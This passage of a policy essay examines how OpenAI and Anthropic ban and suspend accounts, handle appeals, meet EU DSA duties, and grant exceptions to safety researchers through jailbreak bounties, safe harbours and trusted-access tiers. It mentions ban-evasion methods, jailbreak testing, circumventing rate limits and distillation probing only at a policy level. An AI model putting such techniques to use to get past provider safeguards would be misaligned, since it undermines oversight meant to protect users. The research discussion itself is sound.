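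Customers can also find it hard to learn why they were blocked. In September 2025, Microsoft blocked an Azure customer who was testing prompts. The error message mentioned behaviour that "may violate our content policy" and linked to the policy. Nell (2025), in *OpenAI Access Blocked*, asked what had caused the block, whether it would end automatically and how to prevent another in a live product. The last question is the most urgent for a company whose product depends on one model.

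OpenAI describes the thresholds for its biology checks only as "high", so platforms can't tell whether the thresholds depend on the number of risky requests or their share of all traffic. A fixed number would be harder on large apps, which will always have some abusive users, while a share would be harder on a small start-up, where one persistent user could account for much of the traffic.

A model provider is sometimes right to cut off a platform because the platform's product is itself at fault. FoloToy, a toy maker in Singapore, sold an AI teddy bear called Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had explained sexual fetishes in detail in their tests. OpenAI confirmed in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that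 it had suspended FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy took its AI toys off sale and promised a safety audit.

FoloToy resumed sales before the end of the month, after what it called "a full week of rigorous review". Landymore found in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that customers could again choose OpenAI models for the bear, this time two versions of GPT-5.1. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access, so it isn't clear what, if anything, OpenAI required from FoloToy first.

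Reports also disagree about which model gave some of the worst advice. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) attributes the instructions for lighting matches to GPT-4o. Landymore says they came from tests with a Mistral model that customers could also choose. His account is more convincing because he describes the tests in more detail and the OECD entry's summary is AI-generated. If he is right, OpenAI's suspension could not have stopped those answers, because a provider can withdraw only its own model. FoloToy's decision to stop selling the toys gave more protection, at least to families who hadn't yet bought one.

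Safety identifiers would not have helped in this case. A child who asks a teddy bear a question has done nothing wrong, and blocking that child's identifier would have left every other bear unchanged. OpenAI had to act against the company that put the model into the toy.

### Which intermediaries need approval

Suspending a whole organisation could do the most damage when the organisation is an intermediary. If an intermediary sends requests from 500 apps under one OpenAI account, a suspension would cut off all 500, including apps whose users have never broken a rule. Without good identifiers, OpenAI would also have to rely on the intermediary to identify the app that sent a dangerous request, and on that app to identify the user.

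OpenAI published its rule requiring intermediaries to get advance approval on 21 October 2026, and the rule took effect on 20 November. It applies to any service that lets third parties "directly access OpenAI models", but not to an app "solely because" it uses the models to power its own features.

A service like OpenRouter is clearly covered. It is less clear whether the rule covers a chat app that offers a menu of ten models and passes each message on unchanged. The app has its own interface, but its users get almost what they would get from the API. OpenAI could use the word "solely" to argue that such an app does more than add a feature. A company that runs a gateway only for its own employees has a better argument that it is not covered, because employees are probably not third parties. Operators whose services fall between these cases would be wise to ask OpenAI.

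OpenAI's policy includes no criteria for approving intermediaries and no timeline for reviews. OpenAI may well apply tests similar to those it uses for exceptions to its other rules. It would make sense to require an intermediary to verify its customers, forward a separate identifier for each end user, and be able to cut off one app without affecting the rest. Under those conditions, OpenAI would rarely need to suspend the intermediary's whole service.

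Requiring approval may now delay a small intermediary's launch while an established competitor is already running. The delay affects fewer people than the wait OpenAI imposed on ordinary developers until 2022, because far fewer companies run intermediaries than build apps. Each approval can also cover many apps. Unauthorised resellers have no reason to apply, but the rule still helps against them because OpenAI can close a reseller's account for operating without approval, without first having to show that any of its customers misused a model.

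## Correcting wrongful blocks and bans

People whose ChatGPT or Claude accounts are banned by mistake can appeal. OpenAI takes appeals through a link in the ban email or, failing that, a web form. Anthropic's form opens only for users who log in with the banned account. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these appeals correct mistakes, because the companies hold most of the evidence. On its transparency page, OpenAI counts government requests and child-safety reports but gives no overall total for bans or appeals. Anthropic has published both totals for four consecutive six-month periods.

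### Anthropic's bans and appeals

The series below starts with figures from Anthropic (2025) for the second half of 2024. The newest figures, from Anthropic (2026), came out in July. The percentages are approximate because the company rounds its totals.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
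| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In early 2026, Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of its bans and 10.6% of those that people appealed, but neither figure measures how often its bans were wrong. The 0.4% leaves out people who were wrongly banned and never appealed. Someone with a new account, for example, may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and they may differ greatly from those who didn't. Anthropic may also have rejected some valid appeals, and a reversal can be a second chance for someone who did break a rule.

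Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts if the bans it reversed were its only mistakes, or about 1.2 million if its unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The published figures don't show which number is closer to the truth.

The totals also mix very different cases. Anthropic counts breaches of its terms and its rules on supported regions, so the total includes both fraudsters and people who signed up from a country it doesn't serve. If 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to people running fake accounts in bulk, and all 42,000 reversals came from the other 1.4 million, Anthropic would have reversed 3% of the bans on ordinary users.

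*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, calls the appeals process close to useless and concludes that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one. It assumes that most people who appeal are heavy users with real work to lose. But most appeals would also fail if most of the bans were correct.

Anthropic could estimate how often it bans people wrongly by checking a random sample of its bans, including ones nobody appealed. If reviewers who had no part in the original decisions examined 2,000 bans and found 40 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Separate samples for fraud, unsupported regions and jailbreaking would be more useful, because their error rates probably differ widely.

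### Why the number of bans rose eightfold

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump from 1.45 million bans to 11.4 million. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy beside the total. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported-region rules. This broader wording can't explain the jump, because it already accompanied the 1.45 million figure.

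Child-safety violations and distillation campaigns could explain only a small fraction of Anthropic's bans. The company made 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, equal to about 0.1% of its bans. The distillation campaigns it described in February and June involved roughly 49,000 accounts in total, equal to 0.4%.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale doesn't help either, because the changes it describes came after the half-year had ended. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the company wrote that it had expanded its detection and enforcement systems in August and September. The filing does show that customers who broke the rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so not all rule-breakers were using free, throwaway accounts.

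新智元 suggests that Anthropic banned fake accounts in bulk and checked users' locations more closely. Stricter location checks fit the figures better than bulk bans alone, because they affect real people who want their accounts back. If the 10 million extra bans had all been of accounts nobody cared about, appeals should have stayed near 52,000, and the share of bans appealed should have fallen to about 0.5%. But appeals rose almost as fast as bans. The people behind bulk accounts may have appealed in bulk too, and growth in the number of Claude users would also have raised both totals.

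Reversals rose even faster than appeals, by a factor of 25. Anthropic made about 42,000 reversals from 398,000 appeals, compared with the 13,000 or so expected at the previous half-year's success rate. The rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, judged appeals more generously, or undid one faulty rule that had affected many accounts.

### OpenAI's mistakes in 2026

In February, some developers who paid for GPT-5.3-Codex found that the weaker GPT-5.2 was answering them. One subscriber writes in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that they noticed on 12 February that the tool was slower and felt different, then turned on logging and found GPT-5.2's name in the responses. A commenter on a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. The commenter wasn't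 speaking for OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate work.

That bug was probably not the only cause of false flags. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) cites dozens of cases that developers had reported on Codex's GitHub page by the end of April. It adds that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all requests from an account, so a developer whose ordinary work kept triggering the filter could temporarily lose all access to the stronger model.

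OpenAI's clearest admission concerns suspensions on 5 June. "An issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended," OpenAI wrote on its status page, and promised to restore access and deal with the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) records that the incident lasted two hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI took nearly two hours to announce that the suspensions were mistaken. A local news report, *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, notes that the company did not say how many accounts it had suspended or publish an explanation of the cause.

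Some users complained that the correction missed them. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, says that OpenAI restored the accounts of people who waited, but not of those whose early appeals had been rejected. Support staff told Madbaron that they couldn't reopen a final decision, even if the review had come "before a broader fix was in place". Staff later said that the account was banned a day before the mass suspensions and that a specialised team had reviewed it by hand. That may be right, since Madbaron dated the ban to "probably" a Thursday and 5 June was a Friday. Even so, a rule against reopening decisions makes no sense when OpenAI rejected the appeal before it knew about its own mistake.

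A second case is harder to explain by the date. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella received a ban email on 5 June itself and an automated rejection after appealing. Staff first recommended another appeal, then said the outcome was unchanged and they could give no more information. OpenAI may have had separate grounds for this ban, or this may have been a mistake it missed. The user could not tell which, and asked how to disprove an accusation they didn't understand. Staff said the user could request a copy of their data through the company's privacy portal.

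More complaints followed later that month. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber of more than three years says that OpenAI suspended their account on 25 June and answered every appeal automatically. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) that it had wrongly cancelled some subscriptions. This notice doesn't confirm the complaint, because it concerns cancelled subscriptions rather than suspended accounts.

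Complaints like these are good evidence that a problem exists, but they don't reliably show its size. People who got their accounts back within an hour have little reason to post, and some who do post may leave out what they did. A single careful complaint can still expose a fault in the process, such as a final decision that nobody can reopen.

### When a whole organisation loses access

In April 2026, about 70 people at an agricultural technology company received emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme writes that the ban at first seemed personal, because the email included a form for an individual appeal. Colleagues realised that everyone had lost access only when they compared messages. The administrators had received no warning. A day and a half after appealing, the company was still waiting for an answer.

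The company's separate API account kept working, and the company received a renewal bill for it. But the administrators couldn't see the account's usage or charges, because Anthropic had banned the email addresses they used to log in. Employees wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or satellites had caused the ban. They had no way to find out, so they couldn't avoid the subject or explain why the company needed to discuss it.

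新智元 relays a similar complaint from a developer whose team lost more than a dozen projects it had built in Claude. The team appealed with its business registration and proof of its development work, and received a standard rejection. As with alpinisme's account, outsiders can't check what Anthropic had found.

According to Anthropic's current help page, when Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can see which organisation is on hold and request a review. This partly fixes the problem by separating suspicion of the organisation from suspicion of each employee. It would also help if Anthropic gave administrators a single case to follow and kept their access to billing open, neither of which would restore access to the model.

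### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users legally binding rights, which vary by the kind of service. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a hosting service stores information that users provide, while an online platform also makes it available to the public, as a social network or app store does.

| Requirement | Services covered | What it means for a user |
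|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services, including online platforms | The company explains what it did, on what grounds and which content was involved |
| Internal complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms | The user can challenge the decision, and the company can't decide by automated means alone |
| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms | A certified independent body can examine the dispute, but its decision is not binding |
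| Measures against misuse (Article 23) | Online platforms | After a warning, the company can stop handling complaints from someone who keeps filing baseless ones |

Chatbots fit these categories awkwardly. A private conversation is stored in the user's history, but nobody else can see it, while a custom chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store is public. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search feature, custom chatbots, the developer forum and the Sora 1 video tool. It says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but doesn't list them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law. A user in Germany who loses an account over something they published therefore has a clearer claim than one who loses it over a private chat.

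Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, a first for an AI chatbot. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, ChatGPT search averages about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, more than four times the threshold of 45 million. Anthropic says it was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

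OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the new requirements. They include yearly assessments of risks to society, independent audits and access to data for approved researchers, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). An auditor might find a pattern of wrongful bans, but the designation doesn't in itself give a banned user a new right of appeal. The rules on internal complaints and outside dispute bodies apply to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

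A user with the right to outside dispute settlement still has to find a body that will take the case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says the centre accepts disputes about suspended accounts, but only on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. A ChatGPT or Claude user would have to look for another certified body. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that 24,000 disputes were submitted to the centre in the year to March 2026, just over half of them within its remit.

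### What the EU reports measure

Appeals succeed much more often on the large platforms than at Anthropic. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed since the law took effect. Maynard calculates in *DSA appeals* that the largest services overturned about four in ten appealed decisions in the second half of 2025. Many of these cases concern single posts, which are often easier to judge than whole accounts. The gap between Anthropic's 10.6% and the platforms' 30% therefore doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes or that it rejects more good appeals.

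Maynard also found that the services imposed 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in those six months, 92% of them at YouTube. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process. Companies need a defence against people who flood them with appeals, but someone who appeals three times because nobody has explained the decision is not abusing the process.

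OpenAI publishes its European figures in spreadsheets that follow a standard EU format, and it counts warnings as suspensions. If it warned 900 people and suspended 100, a reader would see 1,000 suspensions and might think 1,000 people had lost access. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so it may record two actions for one piece of content if it both hides the content and closes the account.

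The EU format includes figures on the accuracy of automated tools, according to Maynard's guide to the reports. A classifier's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of bans, because a reviewer may correct its mistakes or make new ones. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on the "possible rate of error" but doesn't give the share of bans that were wrong. OpenAI says that trained staff typically review the violations that lead to account terminations, and cites a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test.

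The same report says a person reviews appeals against terminations, but several of the users who complained in 2026 believed only a machine had answered them. Staff may have read their appeals and then sent a standard reply that looked automated, but users have no way to tell.

### The dispute over explanations

A developer posting as sergeykomlev used Codex to build an export tool for his own company's software. It let logged-in users and administrators copy account records from one internal system to another. About a day after finishing, he received a warning for cyber abuse. He appealed and explained the project, but the warning stood. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, he says OpenAI never told him which request had caused the warning, which rule it concerned or what to avoid in future.

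Code that copies account records in bulk can look like data theft, so the export tool may well have triggered the warning. But this is a guess, and he too would have to decide what to do without knowing the cause. He could stop using Codex for anything involving accounts, which would rule out a lot of ordinary software, or carry on and risk a ban. A staff member called his suggestions useful feedback and said there was no timeline to share.

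OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as an opportunity to "review and adjust your usage", but users can do that only if they know what to adjust. The page lists broad reasons for a warning, including harmful content, attempts to bypass safety systems and unusual patterns of use. OpenAI asks people who appeal to supply any relevant context. Someone who doesn't know which conversation is at issue can only describe their work in general, and the reviewer may learn nothing useful.

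But detailed notices can help attackers. A fraudster with 1,000 accounts could send a slightly different request from each and use the notices to work out where the limits are. In one of Anthropic's distillation cases, a lab tried more than 12,000 requests to find the few that worked.

How much an explanation reveals depends on what the user already knows. When a filter blocks a request immediately, the user can see which request it was, so naming the rule reveals little more. But if a ban arrives a day later, a scammer who has had 300 conversations would learn from an explanation which one to conduct elsewhere next time. It is therefore reasonable to explain a first warning more fully than a ban for confirmed fraud.

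Withholding the reason for a block or warning is much harder to defend once a company has accepted that the customer is honest. In *Urgent response to API policy warning need clarification*, OpenAI's support staff tell a customer that they have reinstated his organisation but can't give details of the requests that triggered the warning, and offer a list of possible causes instead. OpenAI had less reason to fear that he would misuse those details once it had decided to restore his access, and without them he could easily trigger another warning.

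### What a fair notice could contain

sergeykomlev asked for three things: the conversation or request, the section of the policy, and a short explanation of the behaviour. This is a sensible core, and a few additions would make it easier to appeal.

| Part of the notice | Why an honest user needs it | How it could help someone evade detection |
|---|---|---|
| What the company restricted, and until when | To know whether to wait, appeal or make other arrangements | Very little, since they can see that they have lost access |
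| The specific rule | To understand the accusation | Slightly, by showing what the company suspects |
| The date and conversation | To find the request and explain it | Somewhat, especially after a delayed ban |
| One sentence on the behaviour | To change it or correct a misunderstanding | Somewhat, if the sentence is too precise |
| Whether a person reviewed the decision | To know whether anyone has considered the context | Very little |
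| How to appeal, export data and settle bills | To limit the damage while waiting | Very little |

The company can leave out the classifier's score, the threshold and any technical signals linking the account to others. If the export tool did cause sergeykomlev's warning, OpenAI could have told him that an automated system had flagged a particular coding session under the rule against unauthorised access, because the code copied many account records at once. It could have added that no person had reviewed the session and that his access was unchanged. He could then have explained that the records belonged to his company. A data thief given the same explanation would learn that copying records in bulk attracts attention, which most thieves probably assume already.

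Some users are banned before they send any messages, so they have no conversation to cite when they contest the ban. 新智元 mentions a person who lost a new account after 15 minutes without sending a message. In such cases, a notice could say that the problem was with the registration, not with anything the user wrote. An honest traveller might then realise that their location or payment card had caused the ban. The notice would tell someone running fake accounts nothing new, because they would already know they hadn't sent any messages.

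Companies could reasonably give less detail when they ban thousands of matching accounts together. They should still allow appeals, because a bulk ban can affect someone who only shares an internet address with a reseller.

Reviewing appeals properly need not be very expensive. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 46 people working eight hours a day. Many appeals would take longer, but the company could probably settle others in seconds, such as a batch of identical messages from one group of fake accounts. The reviewer shouldn't simply rerun the same classifier, because it would probably repeat its mistake.

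A company that discovers a faulty rule should correct every case the rule affected without waiting for appeals. It should start with the people whose appeals it has already rejected, since it may have told them the decision was final, leaving them no reason to try again.

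## Making exceptions for safety researchers and security professionals

Someone has to try a jailbreak to find out whether it works, and trying it usually breaks the rules. A researcher who sends a chatbot 500 requests for phishing messages, to measure how often it refuses, looks a lot like a fraudster, so a company that suspends accounts based on their requests may suspend both.

OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define it. The same policy lets people use its models for research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", provided they don't break its rules on training rival models. Someone who measures how often ChatGPT refuses dangerous chemistry questions may therefore be breaking the policy, even though measuring how well it answers chemistry questions is probably allowed.

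Safety researchers want to test the AI itself, while security professionals want to use it to test other systems, such as a bank's website. Anthropic allows security work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, though its filters may still block some of it. Anyone who wants to attack Claude's guardrails needs Anthropic's authorisation first.

Companies can permit this work in four main ways:

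| Route | Who qualifies | What it allows | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | People the company selects | The tests in the agreement | Researchers the company doesn't know or doesn't want |
| Bug bounty (payment for reporting flaws) | For jailbreaks, mostly accepted applicants | Attacks on particular safeguards | People who study other harms or want to publish freely |
| Safe harbour (a promise not to sue or ban) | Anyone who follows its rules in good faith | Testing with less fear of reprisal | Researchers whose chosen company hasn't made the promise |
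| Trusted access | People and organisations that pass checks | Professional work that filters would otherwise block | People who can't prove who they are, and anyone testing the AI's own safeguards |

Written authorisation gives the company the most control. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI vets applicants to its network of outside testers, commissions the tests and decides who does them. Some members may work only five to ten hours a year. This arrangement suits a company that wants help with a new model, but not an outsider who has spotted a problem the company hasn't asked about.

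### Bounties for jailbreaks

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security bugs. But when Anthropic began testing payments for jailbreaks in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process to pay independent researchers for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of prompts. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants get free access to a model with the same classifiers as the company's most advanced public one, and a set of harmful biological questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer in detail. OpenAI has a similar private programme for biology and doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July (OpenAI, 2026).

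OpenAI's public bounty covers different problems. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* lists ways to evade a ban and answers that reveal a model's internal reasoning, and quotes OpenAI as saying that jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* gives rude language as an example of a result the company won't pay for. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it could take a specific step to fix them.

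Someone who finds a reliable way to make Claude write scam messages has no obvious bounty to claim, although far more people will encounter a scam than a biological weapon. It still makes sense to pay the most for jailbreaks that could help someone make such a weapon.

Anthropic's testers must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they need permission to describe any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy protects the public until the fix, but is harder to justify afterwards. Even then, a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. A time limit on the secrecy would deal with most of that risk and still let researchers publish.

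### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed protecting researchers whether or not a company had invited them. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised images, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

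The proposal gives few details of the other suspensions, to protect the researchers' identities. Its description of the wider effects comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research. These discussions are good evidence that the problem existed, but they can't show how common it was. Some researchers reportedly chose milder attacks or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without risking an account suspension.

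Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would treat their work as authorised under US anti-hacking law. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account it had suspended by mistake.

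In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid harming users, and would stop and delete their copies if a flaw exposed someone else's data. The promises would cover research on every type of output that the usage policy forbids, including scam messages. They could not protect anyone from criminal law, which matters most for sexual images of children, because generating them can be a crime whatever the reason.

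The most important detail is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a company could promise protection and then withdraw it from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent review, and suggested that universities and non-profits could approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan in a similar role for research on social media data. Longpre and colleagues recognised that companies might still choose only a few partners or leave out their critics.

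### What companies and US law have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft by Longpre and colleagues by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although they found the scope unclear. If that extension still applies, it seems to conflict with OpenAI's current ban on unsolicited safety testing. A university researcher could reasonably believe that OpenAI had promised not to sue over a study that its usage policy forbids.

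HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe-harbor text in January 2026. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the text covers tests of safety bypasses and unintended outputs. Its terms address the problem of sole discretion, since a company that adopts it should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

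But companies have to opt in, and HackerOne says the protection is against legal action, without mentioning account suspensions. Most of the reprisals that Longpre and colleagues reported were suspensions, so researchers may need protection from those most often. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment, but neither had replied when it published.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it refused one for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. An official later told Law360 that the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself (*AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*).

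The Copyright Office's reasoning was better for researchers than the result. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the office believes three common techniques don't by themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how fast someone can send requests. Breaking encryption might still violate it, and a researcher could also face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

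The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a study of whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants may not count as security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

The next round of copyright exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets comment deadlines from December 2026 to March 2027, and the exemptions it renews will run from October 2027. Even under a broad exemption, a company could still close a researcher's account. Opening another account after a ban may be lawful under Section 1201, but it still breaks Anthropic's policy.

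### Trusted access for security work

Security professionals have a better-developed route to exceptions. OpenAI launched its programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which discusses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". This could come from a developer repairing a program or a thief with stolen code, so OpenAI considers who is asking as well as what they ask. In August it added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program*.

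| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attempts to break into systems, including writing code that exploits a flaw |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
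| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and offensive tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device the user needs to sign in. An account with looser safeguards is valuable to thieves, and a key is much harder to steal through a fake login page than a password. But honest users who lose every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't reset it.

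Approval doesn't loosen the safeguards on every request. In the Codex app, for example, the user has to switch Daybreak on first. Blue access doesn't loosen safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra; that requires Red access. Organisations with Red access also get GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Its requirements are much stricter above the first tier. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access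 with the US government.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though it says Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand. Approval can be much quicker. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) says Claude blocked their work one morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

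The only indication of scale is from April, when OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4 Cyber*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current guides give no totals for applications, approvals or refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic rejects one applicant in 20 or most of them.

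An identity check also can't show that a tester has permission to attack a system. A verified employee could ask for help breaking into a former employer's network and falsely claim to have a contract for the work. Both companies make users responsible for having permission, and Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Verification therefore works partly as a deterrent, because the company knows whom to hold responsible.

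### Trusted access for biology

Anthropic's usage policy also names a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists whose work resembles weapons research. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says its Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, so most researchers in these fields have to use the less capable Opus models. The company is working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models. It has enrolled the first participants but has not said how many or how it chose them.

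This process is much less open than the one for cybersecurity. A security firm can read Anthropic's requirements and prepare its evidence, while a vaccine laboratory mostly has to wait for more details. Caution is reasonable when a wrongly approved applicant could help cause an epidemic, but publishing basic criteria would help honest laboratories plan their work while revealing little to such an applicant.

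### Who the programmes leave out

Identity checks exclude some people who could do useful work. A freelance tester may have the same skills and contracts as a firm's employee but can't apply for either company's offensive tiers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and a 17-year-old who finds software flaws as a hobby can't join. A power company outside the United States may hesitate to describe its weak points in an application that US officials will help review.

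Cost can also be an obstacle, since both programmes usually require a paid plan or billing account. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* reports that non-profits and volunteers who maintain open-source software can register for supported access. This may help with the cost, but not with the age limit or the programmes' unavailability in some regions.

A larger gap affects people who study the chatbots themselves. Trusted access lets someone use a model to attack software they have permission to test, but the usage policies still apply, including the rules against jailbreaking. To repeat Heiding and Lermen's study of whether chatbots will write phishing emails for older victims, a university team would need special permission from both companies. The jailbreak bounties wouldn't help because they concern biology. Independent testers have no standard way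 to get permission to test for the consumer fraud that these companies most often see.

Researchers who depend on a company's permission may also be less critical of it. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff made it easier to join the company's programmes. They didn't show that chosen testers softened their findings, and a tester who wants a large bounty has good reason to find a serious flaw. But the company still decides what to test, and a researcher who hopes for another invitation may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

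### An excuse for attackers

If an exception covers anyone who claims to be a researcher, attackers will claim it too. Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should be decided afterwards, based on what the person did. Someone who reported a flaw promptly and harmed nobody would qualify, but claiming to be a researcher would not protect someone who used the flaw to steal money.

This answer works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence before anyone pays damages, but less well for suspensions. If an account requests 200 phishing messages, the company has to decide whether to suspend the account before it knows whether the user will publish a paper or send the messages. If the company had promised never to suspend researchers, it would have to take the user's word that they are one.

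Researchers could reduce this problem by registering their tests in advance. They would list the accounts, the kinds of prompts and the dates, and the company could check any flagged activity against that record. A fraudster could also register, but would have to give a name and a plausible institution, and would lose the protection by doing anything outside the plan. Longpre and colleagues outline a similar system.

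Registration could distort the results if the company recognised the accounts and treated them differently. A university could avoid this by keeping the record of registered accounts private and confirming it only if the company suspended a researcher. The researcher might then lose a few days' work but keep the account.

### Approved users who say they were banned

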